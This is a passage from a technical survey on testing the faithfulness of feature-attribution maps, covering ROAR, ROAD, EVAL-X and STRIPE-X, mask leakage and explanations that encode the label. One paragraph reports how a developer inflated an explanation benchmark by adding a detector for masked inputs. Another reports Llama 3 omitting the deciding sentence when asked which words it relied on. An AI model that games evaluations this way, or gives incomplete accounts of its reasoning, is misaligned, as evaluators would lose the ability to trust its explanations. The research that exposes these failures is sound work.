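| SNLI (sentence inference) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
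| bAbI-3 (questions) | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method scores best on every dataset and model. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients does worse than random for the LSTM but has the highest score for RoBERTa. It also needs about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, and Madsen and colleagues think the extra computation is rarely worth it. Attention does well on most datasets, although several earlier papers had concluded that it was unfaithful.

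Redundancy made the most difference on the diabetes records, which average more than 2,000 tokens. The gradient beat random masking there only when the testers recomputed the scores. For most datasets, the largest drop came in the first 10% or 20% of deletions. Those deletions depend most on the original model's scores, which is reassuring about the result's link to that model.

A step of 10% can still remove one piece of evidence and leave its duplicates, so Madsen and colleagues also masked up to ten tokens one at a time. On bAbI-3, with the gradient method choosing the tokens, RoBERTa's performance fell to about 30% after ten tokens were masked singly, but only to 65% after about 30 were masked in one batch. Step size can matter a great deal, although they found that their general conclusions held.

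A later paper, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023), keeps the recomputation but drops the retraining. It fine-tunes RoBERTa once, masking 0% to 100% of the words in half of each batch. The model learns to use redundant evidence when the usual words are missing, so the tester can recompute scores on the same model. Accuracy on intact text did not fall on average across 16 datasets. This is a better solution to the redundancy problem if the developer is willing to deploy the specially trained model.

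### How negative scores leave evidence behind

After ROAR deletes the top-ranked 90% of pixels, the remaining 10% can include those with the most negative scores. A negative score usually marks evidence for a different class, and that evidence can still be useful. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the negative pixels of a handwritten 7 form a 1.

They call this the sign issue and explain it with the idea of secondary evidence. Take two separate groups of features, S₁ and S₂. They are primary and secondary evidence for class y if

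I(S₁;y) > I(S₂;y) ≫ 0 and I(S₂;y\*) > I(S₂;y)

The secondary features carry some information about y but more about another class, y\*, so they can get negative scores when the map explains y. The first theorem of Cai and colleagues states that highest-first deletion increases the information that S₂ carries about y.

An invented example shows how deletion can add information. Suppose there are ten equally common classes of animal, and a mane is visible in every zebra photograph, 60% of horse photographs and no others. The mane gets a high score in the zebra photographs, where the tester deletes it, and a negative score in the horse photographs, where it stays. Before the deletion, a photograph with a mane had a 37.5% chance of showing a horse. Afterwards, every photograph with a mane shows a horse, and the presence or absence of a mane gives 0.23 bits of information about whether the animal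 is a horse, up from 0.08.

The deletion created much of this information, which Cai and colleagues call residual, by treating the two classes differently. Their proof relies on an approximation, but the increase is certain if the feature is more common in class y than in the other classes combined, as the mane is here (60% against 11%).

Madsen and colleagues describe the same mechanism in text. If "and" counts as evidence only for positive reviews, a tester will delete it only from those, so any remaining "and" identifies a negative review. In their experiments, performance sometimes rose as they deleted more words. Recomputing the scores can help, because the new scores may mark the remaining "and" for deletion. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which compares attribution methods on 21 measures, leaves out retraining because it can mislead in some situations.

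#### A feature that helps its class and still scores negative

A negative score can even fall on a feature that supports the class. Most classifiers turn their logits, the raw class scores, into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of y = exp(logit of y) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

A feature that raises the logit for "horse" can raise the logit for "zebra" by more. These invented numbers show the effect of a mane:

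| Class | Logit without mane | Effect of mane | Logit with mane | Probability without | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 0.665 | 0.549 |
| Zebra | 1.0 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.245 | 0.406 |
| Cow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.090 | 0.045 |

The mane adds 0.5 to the horse logit but takes 0.117 off the horse probability. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If ξ(y) is the feature's contribution to the logit of y, the condition is

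1 < exp(ξ(y)) < average of exp(ξ(y\*)) over the other classes

The average weights every class other than y by its probability without the feature, given that the answer is not y. In the example, exp(0.5) is 1.65, which is below the average of 2.70, so the mane is a weak positive contributor. Their second theorem is that every weak positive contributor has a negative attribution to the final probability.

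This correctly describes the probability, since the mane does lower the model's confidence in "horse". An easy precaution is to compute the map for the logit instead, which would give the mane a score of +0.5. Features that lower the logit itself would still have negative scores.

### Ranking by magnitude

The most direct remedy is to ignore the signs and delete the inputs with scores furthest from zero first. The tester would then delete the mane from both horses and zebras. With raw gradients, there is another reason to ignore the signs. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, so a dark pixel with a negative gradient may well support the class.

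Hooker and colleagues had in effect already tested ignoring the signs, because squaring the scores gives the same ranking. Squaring made the base methods slightly better than random deletion, with the largest gain, 8.43 points, for Guided Backprop. Signs may therefore explain why those methods had done worse than random deletion, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared did so much better.

The Birdsnap figures for Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad fit the sign explanation better. A new network reached 65.36% accuracy with only the top tenth of the pixels and 64.54% with only the bottom tenth, compared with about 38% for a random tenth and 66.65% for intact images. This is what one would expect if large negative scores, like large positive ones, fall on the bird.

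On a model that isn't retrained, ignoring signs can make the result worse. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar compared signed and unsigned rankings on their specially fine-tuned RoBERTa, using RACU:

| Method | SST2, signed | SST2, unsigned | bAbI-2, signed | bAbI-2, unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −12.2 | 23.5 | 65.7 | 92.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 105.6 | 45.3 | 136.3 | 98.3 |
| Masking one word at a time | 171.3 | 54.9 | 136.0 | 96.3 |

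Signed rankings can score above 100 because they delete the evidence for the correct label and leave the evidence against it. The model then predicts the wrong label, which lowers accuracy more than masking everything does. The sign issue is a problem for retraining tests in particular, because a fixed model can't learn to reinterpret the evidence that remains. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar caution that the comparison may be unfair to unsigned methods, which can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it.

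### Keeping features and fine-tuning

Ranking by magnitude doesn't solve redundancy, since a spare copy that the model ignores still has a score near zero. Cai and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked features and delete the rest. In their view, this asks only whether the features that a method ranks highest are influential, not whether it finds every relevant one. They propose several versions:

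- Keep and retrain trains a new model from scratch. It is the test that Hooker and colleagues called KAR.
- Keep and fine-tune starts from the original model and adjusts all its weights, using 20% of the training examples.
- Head-only fine-tuning, about 100 times faster than full retraining, adjusts just the last layer (the classification head).
- A companion test deletes features by magnitude and also adjusts only the head.

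The next table gives accuracy with 90% of the pixels deleted. Higher is better in the three "keep" columns and lower is better in the other two.

| Dataset and ranking | Delete, retrain (ROAR) | Keep, retrain | Keep, fine-tune | Keep, head only | Delete by magnitude, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 63.34 | 63.34 | 42.17 | 19.12 | 19.12 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 74.05 | 72.58 | 46.35 | 19.81 | 20.04 |
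| CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad | 84.16 | 83.45 | 62.52 | 23.89 | 20.30 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 79.54 | 83.86 | 69.99 | 31.57 | 19.65 |
| STL10, random | 60.19 | 60.19 | 33.86 | 15.30 | 15.30 |
| STL10, gradient | 62.16 | 60.42 | 36.26 | 19.23 | 13.20 |
| STL10, SmoothGrad | 65.85 | 62.71 | 37.01 | 19.59 | 14.50 |
| STL10, Integrated Gradients | 60.66 | 71.99 | 42.57 | 36.26 | 13.16 |

Integrated Gradients does worse than random deletion under ROAR, but when features are kept instead of removed, it ranks first in every column, and on handwritten digits too. Its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 after full retraining is 0.41 points, well within the variation between runs.

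In the last column, all three methods are slightly worse than random on CIFAR-10 even though the ranking ignores signs, so signs are evidently not the only problem. However, accuracy is already low at that point, which leaves little room for differences.

Integrated Gradients also has a built-in advantage here, because Cai and colleagues fill deleted pixels with the same reference that the method uses to compute its scores. Picard and colleagues had shown how much such a match can help in fixed-model tests. In the digit images, if the reference is black, every blank pixel scores exactly zero, because the method multiplies by the difference from the reference. The strokes cover only about a fifth of the image and take up both ends of the ranking. This would explain why a new network reaches 98.99% accuracy with the top tenth of the pixels and 97.02% with the bottom tenth.

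#### What head-only fine-tuning gives up

Fine-tuning only the head keeps the test close to the original model, but much of the problem with unfamiliar inputs returns because the frozen layers never adapt to images with missing pixels. With a random tenth of the pixels left, accuracy on STL10 is 60.19% after full retraining but 15.30% after head-only fine-tuning. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reaches 12.98% with head-only fine-tuning, compared with 63.53% in the full retraining by Hooker and colleagues and 0.5% without retraining. By this measure, the head-only test is much closer to a fixed-model test than to ROAR.

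Cai and colleagues used the head-only tests for ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer. These are the accuracies with 40% of the pixels deleted:

| Ranking | ResNet-50, keep | ResNet-50, delete by magnitude | Swin, keep | Swin, delete by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.27 | 43.27 | 51.62 | 51.62 |
| Gradient | 36.37 | 32.74 | 49.65 | 54.43 |
| SmoothGrad | 33.99 | 22.64 | 43.77 | 29.82 |
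| Integrated Gradients | 51.89 | 25.72 | 57.39 | 54.91 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 57.55 | 22.26 | 69.33 | 38.52 |

Worse-than-random results therefore also occur when a benchmark keeps features instead of removing them. Deleting the pixels with SmoothGrad's largest scores does great damage, yet keeping the pixels with its highest scores preserves less than keeping random ones. SmoothGrad seems to find relevant pixels, but the signs of its scores don't seem to show which ones to keep.

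On the transformer, Integrated Gradients does little better than random when keeping pixels and slightly worse than random when deleting them. Cai and colleagues treat this as a failure of the method and suggest that the gradient may be close to zero along most of the path from the reference to the image, or that contributions may cancel. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two inputs equal, so both get a score of zero although each affects the output. Adding noise to the path avoids this cancellation, which may be why the smoothed version does much better.

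The explanation is plausible but somewhat inconsistent with their earlier reasoning. They took the success of Integrated Gradients on the small datasets as a sign that the test worked, because there are theoretical reasons to favour the method, but on the transformer they trusted the test over the theory. Finding out whether the test or the theory was at fault would require an independent check of which pixels the transformer used.

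### Why keeping features had looked uninformative

Cai and colleagues argue that KAR looked weak only by comparison, because mixing signed and unsigned maps had inflated ROAR's spread. Readers can check this against the original figures. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest accuracies, in percentage points, first for all twelve maps and then for the six signed ones.

| Maps compared | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Food101, top 10% kept | Food101, top 90% removed |
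|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 17.60 | 59.82 | 16.22 | 74.80 |
| Six signed | 12.50 | 17.31 | 11.86 | 13.95 |

This largely supports Cai and colleagues. ROAR's wide spread between methods comes almost entirely from the difference between signed and unsigned maps. Without that difference, ROAR separates the methods only slightly better than KAR does.

### Does keeping features avoid the problems?

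Keeping the top features makes redundancy less harmful, because a map no longer loses points for ignoring a duplicate feature. But it doesn't stop information about the true label from leaking when each map explains that label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that a model can then predict the label better from the kept features than from the whole input, because the map gives low scores to evidence against the true label and that evidence is removed. In their example, removing "denies" from a discharge note that reads "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

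Suppose two inputs each vote for one of two equally common labels, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. They are both right in 36% of cases, both wrong in 16% and split in 48%. A model that sees both votes can do no better than 60%. If the map explains the true label, it ranks the correct vote first whenever the votes are split. These are the accuracies after retraining:

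| How the tester ranks the votes | Top vote kept | Top vote deleted |
|---|---|---|
| By support for the true label | 84% | 64% |
| By support for the model's prediction | 60% | 60% |
| At random | 60% | 60% |

Keeping one vote gives 84% accuracy, although both votes together allow only 60%. Deleting the top vote leaves one that is wrong 64% of the time, which a new model can learn to reverse. The same map therefore looks excellent when the tester keeps its top feature and worse than random when the tester deletes it.

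Madsen and colleagues argue that this kind of leak can only make a method look less faithful under deletion, but the example contradicts that when the votes are more reliable. If each vote is right 80% of the time, deleting the one that supports the true label leaves 64% accuracy, compared with 80% after random deletion, so the method looks better than random.

Jethani and colleagues prove that, in general, explaining the predicted label prevents the inflated average, because the map then depends only on the input. The map can still overstate the prediction in individual cases. When the votes split, the true chance of the predicted label is 50%, but a model given only the vote for that label will put it at 60%. In a hypothetical example from Jethani and colleagues, a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a clinician who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes may miss the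 evidence that the patient will survive.

Madsen and colleagues used the true label because, when the original model is wrong, deleting the evidence for its prediction can improve accuracy. The score would then partly reflect how often the model errs. This is a real problem, but it seems less serious than letting the label influence which features survive.

Jethani and colleagues also replace the separate retrained models with a single evaluation model trained on random masks, so it can't adapt to any one method's deletion pattern. This matters especially for methods that learn which features to keep. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when such a method trains together with its predictor, the choice of features can encode the prediction. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives necessary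 and sufficient conditions for ruling out such leaks and shows that existing methods don't meet them.

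## Can the shape of the removed region reveal the class?

Suppose a model classifies photographs by whether an object is in the left or the right half. A good attribution map gives the object's pixels the highest scores, so a tester running ROAR paints them grey. This leaves a grey patch where the object was. A network retrained on these images can learn to predict "left" when the patch is on the left, so its accuracy barely falls and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

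*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce mask leakage, in which the pattern of missing pixels can reveal the class regardless of what the remaining pixels show.

Leakage instead raises a map's score when the tester deletes the lowest-scored pixels first. Rong and colleagues imagine a useless map that puts its lowest scores at the top of the image for one class and at the bottom for the other. A retrained network can then classify every image correctly from the position of the gap. High accuracy is a good result in this order, so the useless map gets the best possible score.

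### Splitting the result into three terms

Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Someone who sees both x′ and M can learn about C from the mask first and then the image, or the other way round, and the total is the same:

I(C; x′, M) = I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M)

I(C; x′, M) = I(C;x′) + I(C;M|x′)

The vertical bar means "given", so I(C;x′|M) is the number of bits that the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives the identity that Rong and colleagues use:

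I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining values, which Rong and colleagues think the test should measure. I(C;M) is the information about the class in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would still add once the altered image is known, and it offsets I(C;M).

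A constant fill makes the offset vanish. If the deleted pixels all have one recognisable colour, anyone can read the mask off the altered image. No uncertainty about the mask remains, which in symbols is H(M|x′) = 0. The mask then can't add anything to the image:

0 ≤ I(C;M|x′) ≤ H(M|x′) = 0

All the information in the mask therefore counts towards the result. In the left-or-right example, suppose both sides are equally common and the background is the same everywhere. These are the terms in bits:

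| Fill | Remaining values | Mask | Offset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Background that hides the gap perfectly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A retrained network can be right every time with the grey fill, but can only guess with the other.

A visible mask can make classification more accurate even if it only partly reveals the class. For two equally common classes, the best possible accuracy is at least (1 + I)/2, where I is the available information about the class in bits, and Fano's inequality gives the upper limit. If the mask carries half a bit of class information, the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 89%, even if the remaining pixels add no information.

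The identity is exact, but it doesn't show which source a network uses. Suppose a caption in the corner also names the side, and the map doesn't remove the caption. The altered image then reveals the class with any fill, so the offset is zero, and the first term is zero because the mask already gives the class. The formula therefore attributes the whole bit to the mask, even if the gap is invisible and the network gets the class from the caption.

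### How much masks reveal in practice

Rong and colleagues measured how well masks alone reveal the class on CIFAR-10. They made the masks using Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, and trained a ResNet-18 on them without any pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full images and 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

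A small network trained to detect which pixels had been filled in made almost no mistakes when they were all filled with the same value. A retrained classifier could therefore recover the mask from the altered image, and the mask alone is nearly enough to identify the class.

Much of this information probably comes from shape. A mask that covers a horse is a silhouette of a horse, which people can recognise too. A map may also reveal the original network's prediction, since the map is computed for a particular class. Neither is necessarily a fault in the map. The experiment shows only that a retrained network could rely on the mask. Making the mask harder to find would better show how much it does.

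### Filling gaps from their neighbours

The fill that Rong and colleagues propose, noisy linear imputation, estimates each deleted pixel from the eight pixels around it:

pixel = 1/6 × (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

The weights add up to one. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 are similar enough for this to work, with a correlation of 0.89 for direct neighbours and 0.82 for diagonal ones.

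When two deleted pixels touch, each depends on the other, so the computer solves all the equations together. Take three rows of four pixels, each row reading 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, and delete the middle two pixels of the middle row. Call them a and b. Their equations are

a = b/6 + 0.267

b = a/6 + 0.567

and the solution is a ≈ 0.37 and b ≈ 0.63. The method then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that exactly match the weighted average of their neighbours.

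A constant mid-grey would have put 0.5 in both places and left an obvious gap. The new fill is harder to notice, but it also restores part of the edge between the dark and light halves. For small gaps, this brings back some of the evidence the tester meant to delete. Inpainting has the same problem, but more severely.

The network used to detect filled pixels made far more errors with this fill. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to complete images hid the mask even better, but it added false details, such as new markings on a dog, and did poorly when most of the image was missing. It also needed training and tuning, so Rong and colleagues preferred the linear method.

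Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek* that a fill can in theory rule out leakage entirely if the tester draws the deleted features from their distribution given the remaining ones, because the result then looks exactly like ordinary data. In practice they use a simpler approximation and draw each feature independently. Even the ideal fill might not help a removal test. If every photograph contains one object and the left half is removed, an empty right half implies that the object was on the left, so the ideal fill would paint one back there. A network could again be right every time, even though the mask leaks nothing.

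The next table compares constant fill with linear fill for Integrated Gradients inside SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10. It shows accuracy in per cent after deleting the highest-scored pixels.

| Pixels deleted | Constant fill, retrained | Linear fill, retrained | Constant fill, original model | Linear fill, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.94 | 69.72 | 44.06 | 67.66 |
| 30% | 75.62 | 67.28 | 21.99 | 54.05 |
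| 50% | 74.95 | 67.52 | 14.67 | 45.63 |
| 90% | 65.18 | 60.37 | 10.90 | 24.55 |

With the constant fill, the retrained network's accuracy is almost the same after deleting 50% of the pixels as after deleting 10%, as expected if it uses the mask to predict the class. Hiding the mask lowers accuracy by five to eight points, a real effect but smaller than the 80% accuracy from masks alone might suggest. The linear fill doesn't hide the mask completely, so some leakage probably remains in the second column.

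The original model benefits much more. It comes within about two points of the retrained network when 10% is deleted, but is 22 points behind when 50% is deleted, so the images have become unfamiliar to it again.

### ROAD and its results

ROAD combines this fill with the original model. To test whether ROAD ranks attribution methods consistently, Rong and colleagues ranked all eight methods at each share of pixels deleted and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They repeated the experiment on Food101.

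| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, constant | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, GAN | Food101, constant | Food101, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MoRF and LeRF, original model | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Retrained and original model, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Retrained and original model, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

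On CIFAR-10, a constant fill produced practically no agreement between the two orders of deletion, MoRF and LeRF. Among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last in MoRF and first in LeRF after retraining. With the linear fill, it came first in both, and the VarGrad version came last in both. ROAR's ImageNet results had favoured VarGrad over SmoothGrad, so the choice of fill can change which method appears best, although ROAD is itself sensitive to smooth maps.

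The linear fill also made the rankings from retrained and original models similar, so Rong and colleagues conclude that testers no longer need to retrain. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD, less than 1% of the 3,903 seconds it took with ROAR. A fixed-model test with a constant fill took only 18 seconds, but its rankings had little in common with those from retraining.

Mask leakage can't explain all of this improvement. The original model never trained on images with gaps, so it couldn't have learned to link a gap's shape to a class, though it might still classify a horse-shaped patch as a horse. Yet under a constant fill, its two rankings agreed just as poorly as those of the retrained networks. Unfamiliar inputs are a more likely cause of the original model's poor agreement. The linear fill probably helps retraining tests mainly by hiding the mask, and fixed-model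 tests mainly by making the images look more normal.

A developer can also manipulate a fixed-model test if the deletions are recognisable. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) gave a text classifier a detector that recognised reviews with their top-scoring words removed. For those reviews, the combined system gave the original label zero probability. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while the predictions and explanations for intact reviews stayed the same. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the detector, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

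### Does agreement show that a test is valid?

Consistent rankings are useful, but they don't show that a test is valid. A test that ranked methods alphabetically would also be perfectly consistent, and two tests can agree because they share the same bias.

Rong and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect agreement between MoRF and LeRF might not be desirable. A method could be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, as SmoothGrad-Squared was on ImageNet, and a good pair of tests should show this difference.

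The GAN results make it harder to treat agreement between MoRF and LeRF as a measure of leakage. If leakage were the main problem, the GAN should have produced the most agreement, because it hid the mask best. It produced less than the linear fill did, perhaps because it added details that were not in the original image.

On Food101, the linear fill improved agreement between the orders after retraining, but ROAD itself showed no agreement (−0.03), compared with 0.32 for the constant fill. Rong and colleagues explain that the methods' curves lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that ROAD couldn't reliably separate the methods there.

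The evidence for skipping retraining is stronger. The correlation was above 0.8 in both orders on both datasets, which shows that ROAD is a good substitute for retraining with the same fill. However, we can't tell from rank correlations between tests whether either test puts the most faithful method first.

Some later work overstates how consistently the two removal orders rank methods. *H-Sets* reports only MoRF scores, on the grounds that both orders gave the same results in the original ROAD paper, but the correlation there was at most 0.58 for ROAD itself. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) more carefully describes ROAD as reducing some artefacts without eliminating every shift in distribution. It reports both orders for nine methods on satellite images of burn scars, and the two rankings were identical. The random noise in the fill seems to matter little. *Spectral Integrated Gradients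 for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* ran ROAD on ImageNet with three random seeds, and the scores had standard deviations of at most 0.003.

### Explanations that encode the answer

In the tests so far, mask leakage was a side effect of maps that follow the outlines of objects. Methods that learn which features to keep can leak the class because their training rewards it. Jethani and colleagues (2021) describe this leak in two networks that train together, a selector that picks features and a predictor that receives only those features. The selector identifies the class from the full image and picks a pixel to represent it, and the predictor learns which class each pixel represents.

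One such method, L2X, reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits with a single pixel from each image. The images have 784 pixels, so the choice of pixel can carry up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only about 3.3. The pixel's value hardly matters. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises every extra feature, then the best selector never picks more than one feature.

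A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, a blood test for troponin can show whether a patient's chest pain comes from the heart. If the heart is the cause, a heart scan helps predict the risk of death. Otherwise, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can pick the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without picking troponin, because the choice of image already reveals the troponin result. In artificial data with such a feature, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in all of them.

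Retraining doesn't expose the code, because a new network trained on the same selections can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluation model, EVAL-X, on random masks. It can't learn the code from these masks, because each feature has a 50% chance of being visible regardless of the input. The tester then gives EVAL-X the features that each method selected. This resembles counterfactual training, except that the mask-trained model is used only for evaluation.

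| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

INVASE also trains its selector and predictor together. Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to avoid the problem by training its predictor on random masks instead.

L2X's 11.4% accuracy is about what a classifier would get by always guessing the most common digit. But the random masks used to train EVAL-X leave around 392 of the 784 pixels visible, and almost never fewer than 300, so an image with one visible pixel is unlike EVAL-X's training images too. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel can't identify a digit. Comparisons between methods that select different small numbers of pixels are less certain.

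Jethani and colleagues also asked two radiologists to rank selections from 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08 out of four, and L2X came last with 3.57. The rankings support the EVAL-X result that REAL-X selects useful evidence, but the radiologists couldn't judge whether a network relied on that evidence.

### Whose behaviour does EVAL-X test?

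Hsia and colleagues object that EVAL-X tests an independent evaluator instead of the original predictor. They make the same complaint about ROAR.

They also found that simple tricks can score well on EVAL-X. One trick takes only the predicted label from the classifier and highlights the words in a film review that are most typical of that label in the training data. Given ten highlighted words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. With 100 words, the difference disappeared. If the explainer can query EVAL-X, a single word is enough, as long as it makes EVAL-X give the desired answer.

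The first trick shows that a high EVAL-X score is weak evidence about how a particular classifier reached its answer. It doesn't really show that EVAL-X scores the words incorrectly, because EVAL-X measures how well the visible words predict the label, and "wonderful" predicts a positive review.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, partly answer the complaint that the evaluator is a different model from the one being explained. The tester can explain either the data or the model. To explain the model, the tester replaces the true labels with labels drawn from the model's predictions, so the evaluator learns to predict that model's output from each set of features.

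This makes the test depend on the right model, but it still measures the information a feature carries instead of the model's reliance on it. In the two-copies example, the copy the model doesn't use would score as well as the one it does.

### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues also give a general definition. An explanation consists of a selection and the values of the selected features. It encodes if knowing that the method chose this selection changes the probability of the label, for someone who already knows the values:

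P(label | values, selection) ≠ P(label | values)

This must happen for a share of inputs greater than zero. Their example uses three fair coin tosses, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label copies a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, with a 10% chance of error. An explanation shows a when c is 1, b when c is 0, and never c. If a reader knows only that a is 1, the label is 1 with probability (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. If the reader also knows that the method chose to show a, then c must be 1 and the probability rises to 0.9, so the explanation encodes c.

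ROAR gives this explanation the best possible score. When c is 1, deleting a leaves only b and c, which carry no information about the label. When c is 0, deleting b has the same effect. This is a reasonable way to choose a single feature to delete, since deleting c instead would leave 70% accuracy. The problem arises when someone treats the selected feature as the whole explanation.

EVAL-X uses only the visible values, and its score is the average log-probability it gives to the correct label. With a perfect evaluator and natural logarithms, the scores are:

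| Features shown | EVAL-X score | Encodes? |
|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b as c dictates | −0.33 | No |
| a or b, as c dictates | −0.44 | Yes |
| c only | −0.69 | No |

Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. Among explanations with lower scores, however, one that encodes can outscore one that doesn't, as the last two rows show. This matters when a user limits explanations to one or a few features, because the best possible score may then be unattainable.

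Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X for the information that the selection adds to the visible values. In the coin example, that information is about 0.10 in natural-log units, and with their penalty weight of 20, the encoding explanation's score falls to about −2.5. A large enough weight ranks every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one, but it also magnifies errors in estimating the penalty.

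STRIPE-X also detected encoding in REAL-X. Puli and colleagues built images in which a patch of colour determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always chose the relevant animal and left out the colour. In Jethani and colleagues' artificial data, with no such limit on the number of features, it had selected the deciding feature every time. Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X as avoiding leakage, but their claim and the STRIPE-X result concern different parts of REAL-X. Training on random masks prevents the predictor from learning a code, but the selector can still base its choice on features that it doesn't show.

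Language models can leave out the deciding feature in the same way. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3 to classify film reviews that each contained two adjectives, one for the writer's day and one for the film. In some reviews, the final sentence was an instruction to swap the two. They prompted the model to select every word it had based its choice on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the right adjective but left out the final sentence.

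Oosterhuis and colleagues give a stricter condition, under which a selection leaks nothing only if its probability depends solely on the values of the features it shows. Their proposed method reveals features in stages and chooses what to reveal next based on the values already visible. Ordinary attribution maps generally can't meet this condition, because whether a pixel is in the top tenth depends on the other pixels' scores.

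## Why do smoother maps score better?

Blurring an attribution map often improves its ROAR score. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reported an early case in 2021. It introduced InputIBA, an attribution method that looks for the pixels whose information the network needs for its prediction. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, InputIBA did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, the latter of which searches for a smooth region large enough to preserve the prediction. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the other two methods did better because their maps were smooth. When they smoothed the InputIBA maps, the difference disappeared.

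This result casts doubt on ROAR because the smoothing used no information from the network, the image or the label, only the map itself, yet the smoothed map scored as a better explanation. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) developed this into a general argument in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* and tested it on three datasets. They later rewrote the paper for a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference.

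### What a blur cannot add

The argument starts from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory. Processing a signal can't add information about its source, so a blurred map can't contain any information about the model that the raw map didn't.

Song and colleagues set this out in a causal diagram. The image X and the explainer E, an attribution method applied to one fixed model, determine the attribution map A. The map and the image together determine the altered image X′. The image therefore affects X′ both by supplying the pixels that remain and by influencing which pixels the tester deletes. A ROAR score depends on I(X′;Y), the information about the label that remains after deletion, so both the explainer and the structure of the images can affect the score.

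To separate the two, they keep the image fixed and change only the map. The processed map is Ã, and the image altered according to it is X̃′. The data processing inequality then gives

I(E;A|X) ≥ I(E;Ã|X)

For someone who already has the image, the processed map carries at most as much information about the explainer as the original map. The ROAR score improves when

I(X̃′;Y) < I(X′;Y)

An invented example with two pixels shows that both can be true. The first pixel always equals the label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is an unrelated coin toss. The map is equally likely to come from explainer P, which always scores the pixels (0.8, 0.2), or explainer Q, which always scores them (0.4, 0.6). The processing step replaces every map with (1, 0). The tester deletes the higher-scored pixel and retrains the model separately for each explainer.

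| | Deleted for P | Deleted for Q | Average retrained accuracy | Information about the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original maps | First pixel | Second pixel | 75% | 1 bit |
| Processed maps | First pixel | First pixel | 50% | 0 bits |

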